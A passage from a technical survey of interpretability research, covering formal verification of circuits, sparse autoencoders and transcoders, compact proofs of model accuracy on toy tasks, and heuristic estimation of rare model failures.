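The controls are more informative. In one, the researchers replaced each head with a random program from a different category, such as a grammatical rule instead of a positional one. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5% to 10% of heads replaced. This shows that a wrong pattern does great harm, but not that the right program captures much. A head that normally attends to the first token may add almost nothing to the residual stream, and a wrong pattern would make it add unwanted information at every token. The categories also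 overlap more than the researchers intended, so some of the "wrong" programs may have been close to right.

In the other control, they deleted the heads in the same order by setting their contribution to zero. Programs gave lower perplexity than deletion at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama. In TinyLlama, the two gave indistinguishable perplexity until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. On the multiple-choice tests, the two gave nearly the same results until about half the heads in GPT-2, and a third in TinyLlama, had been replaced or deleted.

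That largely undermines the conclusion about 30% to 40% of heads, at least for these two models. If a model answers equally well without a head, we can't tell from its answers whether the program explains the head. Hayes and colleagues themselves think the first heads they replaced mostly attend to the first token and could be removed with little effect.

Other work supports this reading. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models and found that, on average, they could zero more than 12% of heads on a given input while keeping accuracy on a broad knowledge test within one percentage point. Measuring the size of a head's output was usually the best way to find such heads. Looking only for heads that attend to the first token missed many of them, because a head can spread its attention over several tokens and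 still output almost nothing. The overlap score can't detect this either, because it uses only attention weights.

A better measure would be the share of the loss recovered, as with SAEs. Suppose replacing a group of heads with programs raises the loss by 0.15. If deleting the same heads raises it by 0.50, the programs have recovered 70% of what the heads contribute. If deletion raises it by only 0.16, they have recovered 6%. Giving every head the same first-token pattern would also help show how much the more specific code adds. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama do suggest that the programs capture something real, but the multiple-choice results add little evidence for this.

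### What stays neural

Even a perfect program of this kind explains only a head's attention weights. It does not explain the MLPs or what information the head moves, which the head's learned matrices determine. For the previous-token head in the Mary-and-John sentence, we could not tell from the program whether the head copies the name "John" itself, its position or the fact that it is a name.

The program also computes attention weights from the text, whereas the head computes them from the residual stream, which contains the results of earlier layers. If a researcher patches an earlier layer, the head may start attending to another token, but the program's attention weights stay the same because the text has not changed. A program can therefore predict a head's behaviour on ordinary text without describing how the head gets the information it uses.

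### Why running code is not a guarantee

Every result so far on matching a program to a language model's heads comes from sample texts. Lee and colleagues show that samples can mislead even in a simple case. One of their models counts how often each number occurs in a list, and the program extracted from it was right on every list in the test sample. A solver, which searches for inputs that break a stated rule, then found that for a list of seven 4s the program should output 7 at every position but outputs 6.

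The code made the cause easy to find. The program does count seven 4s, but it chooses its answer from labels that only go up to 6, because no list in the training data had needed a 7. Another model of the same design failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible lists of up to seven numbers, about one in 8,000. A test of 2,000 lists drawn uniformly at random would miss every failure about 78% of the time. The researchers added lists with larger counts to the training data, trained five new models, and found that all five answered correctly on every possible list.

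Lee and colleagues could check everything because the lists were short. For a related task, the solver took about 100 minutes on inputs of length seven and did not finish within eight hours on length eight. Exact code can also be hard to understand. Their program for ranking numbers by frequency has over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. They could trace why it gave particular wrong answers but could not work out the whole algorithm.

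They were also checking programs against a task with known right answers. To prove that one of Hayes and colleagues' programs matches its head, someone would have to compare it with the head itself, on every text in a stated set and within a stated margin. The head's attention weights depend on everything the earlier layers compute, so the proof would need to bound those layers too. It would have to handle rescaling steps, products of queries and keys, and the exponentials in the attention formula. Some programs may also call a grammar parser that is itself a trained neural network, which the proof would have to cover. Someone would then need to show that a small error in the attention weights can cause only a small change in the model's output.

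In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) got a proof for one program head by changing almost everything that makes this difficult. Somani started with a model the size of GPT-2 small, built with simpler attention and MLP functions, and removed its rescaling steps, which raised the loss by only 0.0087. The task was to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark on 1,280 fixed prompts. The program could use only the identities and positions of tokens, so it needed no parser.

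Somani then froze the rest of the model and retrained only the matrices that determine what the program head moves. The resulting circuit consists of the token vectors, the first MLP and the program head. Somani proved that this circuit chooses the right mark on all 1,280 prompts, and that it still does so if every number in the final residual stream shifts by up to 0.01. The first claim could be checked without a solver by running the prompts, but running examples cannot establish the second, because it covers infinitely many shifts.

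The proof covers the rebuilt circuit and does not show whether the original head worked like the program. It also holds only for inputs on the list, and Somani reports a short artificial input outside the list on which the circuit fails.

The full model also does not depend much on the program. In earlier attempts, Somani replaced two heads with programs and retrained the whole model, which then gave the right answers even with both programs removed. Most of this ability predated the programs, since deleting the two heads from the original model still left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct. Freezing the other parts prevented training from creating a new way to answer without the program, but it left the existing one in place.

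## Proofs that an explanation holds for every input in a set

Verifiers can prove claims about every small shift in the residual stream, like Somani's, because they handle whole ranges of numbers at once. Researchers have used verifiers to show that a few words are enough to determine a classifier's answer, that a circuit matches its model, and that a replacement network stays close to the layer it replaces.

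### How a verifier bounds a network

A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to prove that the network's output meets the condition for every input in the set. The set is often a box around one input, in which each number may change by at most $\varepsilon$. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false statement, and complete if it also certifies every true statement when given enough time. Exact solvers are complete for networks whose only nonlinear function is the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, but they can handle only small and medium-sized networks.

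Faster verifiers are incomplete. They compute a region guaranteed to contain every possible output and certify the condition if the whole region meets it. If the region is too large, the result is inconclusive, even when the condition is true.

The simplest way to compute such a region is to push intervals through the network. Suppose a network $f$ has one input $x$ between 0 and 2 and two neurons, and a researcher proposes a straight line $g$ as a simpler stand-in:

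$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad g(x) = 0.9x.$$

The first neuron lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so $f$ lies between −0.2 and 2. The stand-in $g$ lies between 0 and 1.8. The difference $f - g$ is therefore at least $-0.2 - 1.8 = -2$ and at most $2 - 0 = 2$. This bound is sound but useless, because neither function ever exceeds 2. The difference could reach −2 only if $x$ were 0 in the first neuron and 2 everywhere else at the same time.

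A better method keeps track of how each quantity depends on $x$. The first neuron equals $x$, since $x$ is never negative. The second neuron's input runs from −1 to 1, and over that range

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) = 0.5(x-1) + e, \qquad 0 \le e \le 0.5.$$

Substituting this gives

$$f - g = x - 0.2(0.5x - 0.5 + e) - 0.9x = 0.1 - 0.2e.$$

The $x$ terms cancel, and the difference lies between 0 and 0.1. These bounds are exact, because the two functions agree at $x = 0$ and differ by 0.1 at $x = 1$.

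This rarely works as well in larger networks. Every neuron whose input range includes zero adds an error term, and the verifier lets these terms vary independently, although they all depend on the same input. The errors also compound across layers, because a neuron whose input runs from $-a$ to $a$ can have an error term as large as $a/2$, so wider ranges in one layer produce larger errors in the next. Wider ranges also include zero more often, so more neurons contribute errors.

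Many verifiers tighten the bounds by splitting the input set. In the example, splitting it at $x = 1$ removes the error term, because each neuron is then linear on each half. But each additional neuron that is split can double the number of pieces.

According to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), verifiers now routinely handle moderately large image networks, but transformers remain a significant challenge. This is partly because attention multiplies queries by keys, and both are uncertain. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that a verifier can enclose the output of attention layers and MLPs, but after several layers the enclosure is often too loose to be useful.

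### Words that are enough to fix an answer

The earliest proofs about explanations treat the network as a whole and show that part of the input determines the output. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) calls a set of input features a sufficient reason if fixing their values guarantees the model's decision, whatever the other features are. The whole input always qualifies, so researchers look for small sets. A sufficient reason is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. A weaker, probabilistic version requires only that the decision stay the same for most values of the other features, which allows smaller sets.

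Whether a set of features is sufficient depends on what values the other features can take. Suppose a classifier adds up the scores of the words in a review and labels the review negative if the total is below zero. A three-word review contains "terrible", which scores −3. If each of the other words can be replaced by anything scoring up to 1, the total is at most −1, so "terrible" is a sufficient reason. If replacements can score up to 2, the total can reach 1, so the explanation must include another word.

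*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to classifiers that judge whether film reviews and tweets are positive or negative. The classifiers represent each word as a vector. Each word outside the explanation can vary only within the smallest box that contains the vectors of its $k$ nearest neighbours, where $k$ might be 15 or 25. If those words could take any vector, the only sufficient reason would usually be the entire text.

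One of their algorithms selects a small set of words and passes it to a verifier, which either proves that the set is sufficient or returns a counterexample. Any sufficient set must include at least one of the words that the counterexample changed. The algorithm then finds the smallest set that includes at least one changed word from every counterexample so far, and passes that set to the verifier.

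These explanations can expose mistakes. One classifier labelled the review "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative, and the explanation showed that it relied on "not" and did not account for the double negative. The method can also detect bias. If every sufficient reason includes an actor's or director's name, changing only the names can change the classification.

La Malfa and colleagues also checked explanations from Anchors, a popular method that finds sufficient words by sampling. On average, the classifier's answer stayed the same for at least 97% of the sampled replacements. But the verifier could prove at most 12.5% of these explanations sufficient over the boxes, and for one classifier it could prove none. Part of the gap arises because sampling misses rare failures. The boxes may also contribute, because they contain many vectors that match no word, so a counterexample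 may not correspond to any possible text. The researchers acknowledge that Anchors is not designed to give this kind of guarantee.

These classifiers are small non-transformer networks that read at most 100 words. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) avoids verification by training a classifier to pick out the words sufficient for its verdict. It tests those words by replacing the rest of the text with either a mask token or random words, but neither test covers every possible replacement. In one review, "don't" and "off" were among the few words needed to keep the verdict negative when the others were masked. Explanations had to be longer on average when the replacements were random words.

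### Circuits that match a model over a region

Hadad and colleagues studied parts of the network instead of parts of the input. Their basic requirement is that a circuit's output stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of the model's on every input in a region. Because a verifier accepts only one network, they place the model and the circuit side by side in a single network with a shared input, then use the verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs. The hand calculation above did the same with $f$ and $g$.

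The search for a circuit starts with the whole model and goes through its components one by one, from the output backwards. It removes a component if the verifier proves that what remains still matches the model over the region. A second search, run for comparison, works the same way but tests the match only on the original images.

They did this for four image networks, with neurons or filters (units that detect one pattern across an image) as the components. Each circuit had to explain the network's output on three images, and each region allowed almost invisible pixel changes. The table gives averages over at least 100 circuits per network.

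| Network | Components | Size of tested circuit | Tested circuits that hold over the region | Size of proved circuit | Time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

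Most of the tested circuits failed somewhere in the region. The proved circuits needed only a few more components, and they all hold over the region by construction, because the search never removes a component without a proof.

The failure rates depend heavily on the standard a circuit must meet. In the main results for the digit network, the logit of the right digit must stay within 2 of its value in the full model. When the right digit instead had to keep at least half of its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the tested circuits passed, and they averaged 5.2 neurons, compared with 12 for the proved circuits.

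The size of the region matters even more. When Hadad and colleagues made the region five times as wide for the digit network, the proved circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons. The guarantee then covers more inputs, but a circuit that includes almost the whole network explains very little.

### Circuits that survive any patch in a range

The proofs in the table set everything outside the circuit to zero, which may put the network in an unnatural state. Hadad and colleagues' other guarantee lets the rest of the network take any activations that it would have on some input in the region $\mathcal{Z}$. For a fixed image $x$, they require

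$$\|f_C(x \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(x)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in \mathcal{H}_{\overline{C}}(\mathcal{Z}),$$

where $\overline{C}$ is everything outside the circuit and $\mathcal{H}_{\overline{C}}(\mathcal{Z})$ is the set of activations that inputs in $\mathcal{Z}$ produce there. To check this, they run the full model on a second input $z$ and wire its activations into the circuit's copy of the network. The verifier then has to cover every $z$ in the region.

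Circuits from searches that used zeros or averages satisfied this condition only 33% to 63% of the time. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because it tests those circuits with a different kind of patching from the one used to find them. The proved circuits were about the same size, and for the digit network they were smaller (17 neurons, compared with 20 for the search with zeros). But on CIFAR-10, where the tolerance was tight, the proved circuit kept 65.6 of the 72 filters on average and took an hour and a half to find. The verifier also ran out of time on 31% of the comparison checks for that network, and the percentages above exclude those cases.

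### Four meanings of "minimal"

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four standards of minimality, and their XOR network with six nodes separates them.

| Standard | Requirement | Example in the XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential | Nodes 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the match | Nodes 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller part of the circuit matches the model | Nodes 2 and 4 |
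| Cardinally minimal | No circuit with fewer components matches the model | Node 1 |

Stronger standards of minimality usually take more calls to the verifier. For a network with 72 components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about 7 calls. Repeating passes until no single component can be removed may take as many as 2,628 calls and guarantees only local minimality.

The search gets stuck when adding a component can break a match. In the XOR network, node 1 alone matches, but adding node 2 breaks the match, so a search that removes one node at a time can't get from nodes 1, 2 and 3 to node 1. If adding components never breaks a match, a property called monotonicity, a single pass of 72 calls is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit.

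Hadad and colleagues prove that their two guarantees together imply monotonicity under two conditions. First, the region for patching must contain the region for inputs. Second, combining some components' activations from one input with other components' activations from another must always give a state that some input in the region produces. Few trained networks are likely to meet the second condition exactly, because Grant and colleagues' result on patching implies that such combinations can produce states outside almost any natural set of activations.

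Monotonicity also makes it possible to prove that no smaller matching circuit exists. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal breaks the match even when every other component stays. Every matching circuit must therefore contain at least one component from every blocking set, and a smallest set that does so is a smallest matching circuit. La Malfa and colleagues applied the same logic to words.

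Finding every blocking set is impractical, but a partial list gives a lower limit on the size of any matching circuit. Hadad and colleagues listed the blocking sets of up to three neurons for 50 images of digits. In some cases the limit equalled the size of the circuit that the ordinary search found, so that circuit would be as small as possible, provided the network is monotonic.

### A guarantee that reaches GPT-2 small

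*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a different guarantee, which concerns the examples researchers use to find a circuit. It works on a language model because it does not require a verifier. The method deletes each example with probability $p$, runs an ordinary circuit search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit only if the search selects it in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs, allowing for sampling error.

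The random deletion removes any given example in a share $p$ of the runs, so changing one example can affect at most a share $1-p$ of them. With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the default for image models, a component that the search selected in 95% of runs would still be selected in at least 55%, which is a majority. With $r$ changes, a majority is guaranteed if $p^r \ge 1.5 - \tau$, which here allows only one change. Anani and colleagues estimate the shares from a finite number of runs, so they state their guarantees with 99.9% confidence.

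On the Mary-and-John task, the certified circuit in GPT-2 small had 58% fewer connections than the ordinary one and was as accurate. The certificate covers only how the circuit depends on the examples, not whether it matches the model. The accuracy figures come from ordinary tests.

### Features under synonyms and paraphrases

Ladner and Althoff applied verification to replacement networks for language models. They first asked whether the features that researchers read from a replacement network stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. They took sentences from Wikipedia, picked a word in each with many dictionary meanings, such as "culture", and paraphrased the text before that word at three levels. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a synonym, a medium one replaces every content word, and a major one is a language model's rewrite of the sentence.

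They compared the 20 strongest features at the chosen word before and after the change. They measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. For example, if the lists share 10 features, the overlap is $10/30$, or 0.33. The table gives the average over layers.

| Model | Replacement network | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
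| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The lists overlap least for the GPT-2 SAE, where they share about 11 of 20 features after a minor change and fewer than 5 after a major one. Ladner and Althoff highlight drops of 73% and 95%, but these come from the worst layer of that SAE. The lists for the GPT-2 transcoder still share about 14 features after a major paraphrase.

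These figures give the lowest overlap that an attack found in a box of activations, not the overlap between real paraphrases. For each sentence, the researchers recorded the activation at the chosen word for every paraphrase they had and drew the smallest box around these activations. Most points in the box correspond to no sentence. If a sentence has only one paraphrase, the two activations are opposite corners of a box that, for GPT-2, can have $2^{768}$ corners. The real overlap between a sentence and its paraphrase could therefore be much higher than these figures.

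The paper's opening example has the same weakness. In a request for instructions on culturing a sample with laboratory equipment, four biology-related features are active on the word "culture" in Gemma 2 2B. According to the paper's appendix, these features disappeared at a point within the box found by an attack meant to suppress them, but the paper presents their disappearance as the effect of a harmless synonym, such as "somebody" for "someone".

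### A certified gap at each layer

Stable features would not be enough to make a replacement network trustworthy. Ladner and Althoff imagine one whose features never change because it ignores its input. They therefore also require the replacement to match what it replaces. For a set $\mathcal{H}_k$ of activations at layer $k$, an SAE is $\delta$-equivalent to the model if

$$\|h - \mathrm{SAE}_k(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}_k,$$

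and a transcoder is $\delta$-equivalent if

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}_k(h) - \mathrm{TC}_k(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}_k.$$

The symbol $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ means the largest error in any entry of the vector. Ladner and Althoff call a replacement network faithful if $\delta$ is "sufficiently small", but they set no threshold.

Their verifier works like the better method in the hand calculation, using a straight line and an error term for each feature. The GPT-2 SAE has 24,576 features, so tracking them all separately would be slow. But each feature's line depends only on the range of its input, which is easy to compute exactly for a box. The researchers can therefore combine the encoder, the lines and the decoder into one 768 × 768 matrix, which reduces the computation for this part by a factor of 32. They used the proof assistant Lean to check the steps they added.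 A typical proof for one sentence at one layer took under 90 seconds on a laptop.

For each sentence and layer, they searched for the smallest $\delta$ that the verifier could certify and used attacks to find the largest error they could produce. The true worst case lies between these two values.

At layer 1 of GPT-2, the median certified error of the SAE was below 1, about as much as the residual stream itself varies between paraphrases. The certified errors grow in later layers, and Ladner and Althoff think they become too large for meaningful interpretation. Loose bounds can't fully explain this growth, because the errors that the attacks found grow too. But $\delta$ is an absolute error and each layer has its own box, so some of the growth could come from larger activations or wider boxes in later layers.

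For the Llama SAE, the bounds loosen as the set widens. At layer 1, the median certified error for minor paraphrases was 0.225, about four times the largest error that attacks found. For major paraphrases it was 1.9, about ten times the largest error found. This SAE keeps only its 32 strongest features, and for minor paraphrases the verifier could not determine whether about 5,300 of the 131,072 features would be among them. For major paraphrases it could not determine this for almost any feature. The certified errors also grow with depth in the other models, but Ladner and Althoff did most of their detailed work on GPT-2.

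### Training a replacement network for verification

Ordinary SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction only at the activations in the training data. Ladner and Althoff retrained the GPT-2 SAE at layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the region that the verifier computes for the SAE's errors. This cut the median certified error by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14, which makes the SAE easier to read. The paper also reports a reduction in volume by a factor of about $10^{779}$, which is the same 90% reduction compounded over 768 dimensions.

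After this training, the median certified error was still about 50, although the activations in a typical box vary by only about 0.7 in either direction. For a quarter of the test sentences, the certified error was above 870. Because $\delta$ measures the largest error among 768 numbers, one badly reconstructed number could make it this large.

The training also increases the certified error near the original activations. In another test, Ladner and Althoff gave every sentence a box of the same size. When activations could vary by only 0.01, the median certified error was 11 for the ordinary SAE and 30 for the retrained one. The retrained SAE had the smaller error only for wider boxes.

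The verifier can also prove that some features remain among the top 20 everywhere in the box. It computes the lowest value a feature can take in the box and counts how many other features could reach that value. If fewer than 20 could, the feature is certain to stay in the top 20. After retraining, only 2 or 3 of the original top 20 passed this test, and Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that this is not a substantial improvement.

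They attribute this result to GPT-2 itself, which predicts a different next word after 21% of minor paraphrases. If the model's computation changes, the features in a faithful replacement network should change too. GPT-2's sensitivity to paraphrasing probably explains some of the loss, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other possible causes, such as an unstable SAE or a box that contains much more than paraphrases.

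### From single layers to a whole model

None of these proofs covers every paraphrase of a sentence, because the box at each layer surrounds the activations of the paraphrases the researchers tried, and an untried paraphrase could fall outside it. A full proof would start from all possible synonyms at the model's input and follow the resulting set through every attention layer and MLP.

Ladner and Althoff propose doing this one block at a time, where a block is an attention layer and the MLP after it. The verifier would compute the set of outputs a block can produce from inputs in its box, then check that this set fits inside the next block's box. If the check succeeds at every step, the separate proofs combine into one for the whole model.

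The sets do not currently fit. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the box is about five times too small. Enlarging the box would loosen the bounds. When Ladner and Althoff widened the uniform box from 0.01 to 0.1, the ordinary SAE's median certified error rose from 11 to 320. They suggest giving the verifier more time or retraining parts of the model itself to make it less sensitive to small changes, but they have not yet combined the layers into a proof for a whole model.

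## Proofs of accuracy and estimates without proof

For very small models, researchers have proved statements about the whole model rather than single layers, using an explanation of how the model works to shorten the proof. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded the first of these proofs, doubts that the approach can work for large networks. It is developing ways to estimate how often a model fails, without a proven limit on the estimate's error.

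### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove lower bounds on accuracy. For a model $M$ and a stated distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs, they prove that

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[M(x)\ \text{is correct}\big] \ge b.$$

The proof has two parts. The first is a verifier program that reads the model's weights and returns the number $b$. The second is a mathematical argument that $b$ never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights. Researchers write this argument once, then run the program on a particular model. The record of that run completes the proof.

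Two programs can return a valid lower bound on a model's accuracy without any explanation of the model. One always returns 0, which is valid but useless. The other runs the model on every input and returns the exact accuracy, but this soon becomes infeasible as the number of inputs grows. An explanation helps if it leads to a program that is much faster than the exhaustive check and still returns a number close to the true accuracy. The program may use the explanation only as a hint, so a false explanation can lower the bound but never push it above the true accuracy. A proof is called compact if it takes less computation than checking every input. An explanation can also be graded by how much computation its proof takes and how close the bound is to the true accuracy.

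### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested this on a task called Max-of-K, in which a model reads K numbers and must output the largest. In the main experiments, K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63. The model is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. There are $64^4$, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, few enough to check them all. Adding a fifth number would multiply that count by 64. They trained 151 models from different random seeds, whose accuracy averaged 99.92%.

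The explanation is that the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a 40 gets about 41 times as much as a 37. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path, which carries the last number to the output without passing through the head.

One proof uses this structure to check triples of numbers instead of whole inputs. In the input 17, 5, 40, 23, for example, the largest number is 40, and the last number, 23, matters because the model gives its answer at that position. Gross and colleagues prove that the model must be right on this input if it is right on all the simpler inputs that contain only 40, 23 and one of the other two numbers, such as 17, 17, 40, 23. Roughly, this works because the head outputs a weighted average, and a mixture of 17 and 5 can't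 push the model closer to a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. The proof checks at most $64^3$, or 262,144, triples, with a few variations of each.

Cheaper proofs look at only two numbers at a time. They have to take the worst case separately for parts of the model that in fact depend on the same number, which can ruin the bound. Suppose the model's lead for the right answer includes $f + g$, and both parts depend on a number $y$:

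| | $y = 0$ | $y = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 0 | 10 |
| $g$ | between −0.1 and 0.1 | between −10.1 and −9.9 |

The sum is never below −0.1, but adding the separate minimums of $f$ (0) and $g$ (−10.1) gives a bound of −10.1. Moving the average of $g$ for each $y$ (0 or −10) into $f$ fixes this. The new $f$ is then always 0, the rest of $g$ is never below −0.1, and the bound is exact. This trick works only if someone knows which parts of the model vary with which numbers, and that knowledge comes from the explanation. Gross and colleagues used the trick to double the accuracy they could prove with about the same amount of computation.

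| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check triples | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs, with the averaging trick | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, without it | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Check pairs, with a simplified description of attention | 4 million | 67.5% |

Checking triples takes about four million times less compute than running every input and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. Checking pairs instead reduces the compute by only another factor of 16 and the proven accuracy by another 25 points. Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they think this is partly because they don't understand how the weights carry it out.

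### How small unexplained errors add up

The explanation leaves out many small effects, and a proof must allow for the most harmful way they could combine. For example, the direct path contributes almost nothing to the model's answers, but when the researchers simplified it and used a standard bound for what the simplification left out, the proved accuracy fell to 0.0003%. A bound designed for this situation brought it back to 63%.

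Suppose the right answer leads by 2 logits, and 10,000 unexplained contributions can each change that lead by up to 0.001 in either direction. If they all reduce the lead by the maximum amount, it falls by 10 and the answer changes. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is at most $0.001 \times \sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 0.1. The model is then almost certainly right, but a worst-case proof can't rely on the cancellation unless someone proves that it happens.

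Multiplying matrices makes this worse. The head's attention scores come from a product of several matrices. In the full product, one pattern is about 600 times stronger than the next, so a description that keeps only that pattern is nearly exact. Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each matrix separately to avoid computing the full product. Each simplification left a small error, but the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial.

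Depth has the same effect. A large random matrix, scaled so that it preserves the length of a typical vector, roughly doubles the length of the vector it stretches most. A proof that doesn't use the direction of an error must allow for this doubling at every layer, so its bound on the error grows by a factor of 1,024 over ten layers. Language models have dozens of layers, and explanations of them leave out a substantial amount, as the reconstruction errors of transcoders show.

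Gross and colleagues suspect that such errors often don't build up in a real network for any short, readable reason. If so, better explanations would not solve the problem. The researchers suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of the typical case, the approach the Alignment Research Center has taken.

### Proofs for addition and permutations

The Max-of-K models have no MLP. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) analysed a 512-neuron MLP in a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59 (so 40 + 30 gives 11). Earlier researchers had described the MLP's inputs and outputs as waves of a few frequencies, but had found out how it turns the inputs into the outputs only by running every input.

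Yip and colleagues found that each neuron acts like a thin rectangle in a numerical estimate of the area under a curve. With infinitely many neurons, the estimate would become exact:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a possible answer and $k$ is one of the frequencies. The right side is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. The widths of the rectangles and the steepest slope of the curve limit how far the sum can be from the integral. Computing this limit takes time proportional to the number of neurons, however many inputs there are.

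For the model studied most closely, the proved upper bounds on the relative error were between 48% and 70%, while the actual errors were between 3% and 5%. The proof therefore shows that the integral captures part of what the MLP does, but the bounds are at least ten times the actual errors. The proof covers only this step and does not bound the model's accuracy.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proved accuracy bounds for networks with a nonlinear layer. The networks combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, and so 14,400 possible inputs. The verifier first builds an idealised network that exactly follows the explanation of how the real network works, and is so symmetric that a single run is enough to check it. For each input, the verifier then checks whether the right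 answer's lead in the idealised network is larger than the most that the real network's outputs could differ from the idealised ones. If it is, the real network must be right on that input.

Of 100 trained networks, 45 had a proved accuracy of at least 95%, but about half had a bound of 0%, and the average bound was 50.4%. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running every input. An older explanation of the same kind of network gave a bound of 0% every time. That explanation had passed intervention tests, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that the same tests also supported it on a network it could not describe, so the proofs were the stricter test in this case.

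An explanation may be right even if its bound is 0%, because the proof built from it may be too loose. Many of the failures here were informative, though. The researchers found that 45 networks departed from the new explanation in identifiable ways, and the average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%.

People wrote all these proof strategies by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to extending them to larger models. It proposes deriving proofs from a crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but shares features across layers, though it does not construct a formal proof this way. Automating the proofs would still not solve the problem of accumulating errors. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, favour compact proofs for judging explanations, but they note that nobody knows how to get informative bounds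 for much larger models.

### Estimating from the weights

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large neural networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". The center instead proposes presuming that quantities inside a network are independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise, and then revising the estimate. Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out this idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). Filan (2023), who interviewed Xu, describes their aim as formalising heuristic mathematical reasoning. In the example with 10,000 small contributions, the presumption gives a typical error of about 0.1, whereas a proof has to allow for an error of 10.

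The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), by Eric Neyman, gives an example in which a program labels a model's output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds on one input in a million, so if they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Estimating that chance by random testing would take about $10^{18}$ runs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

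Now suppose that the second condition holds whenever the first does. The chance is then $10^{-12}$, a million times higher. An estimator can correct its answer only if it has information about this connection.

The center expects an algorithm, not a person, to read the explanations that such estimators use. The explanations might be as large as the network and just as hard to understand. If this approach succeeded, it would provide reliable predictions about a model but not the kind of understanding that most interpretability researchers want.

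### The conjecture about sampling

Random sampling is a demanding standard because, whatever the network does inside, the average of $N$ runs has an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by $N$. Neyman conjectures that every network has a short explanation that would let an estimator be at least as accurate in the same time. The center calls this the matching sampling principle.

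Let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on a random input $x$ in a context $c$. The estimator $G$ receives the weights, the context, an explanation $\pi$ about as long as the weights at most, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. It may run for about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and it must satisfy

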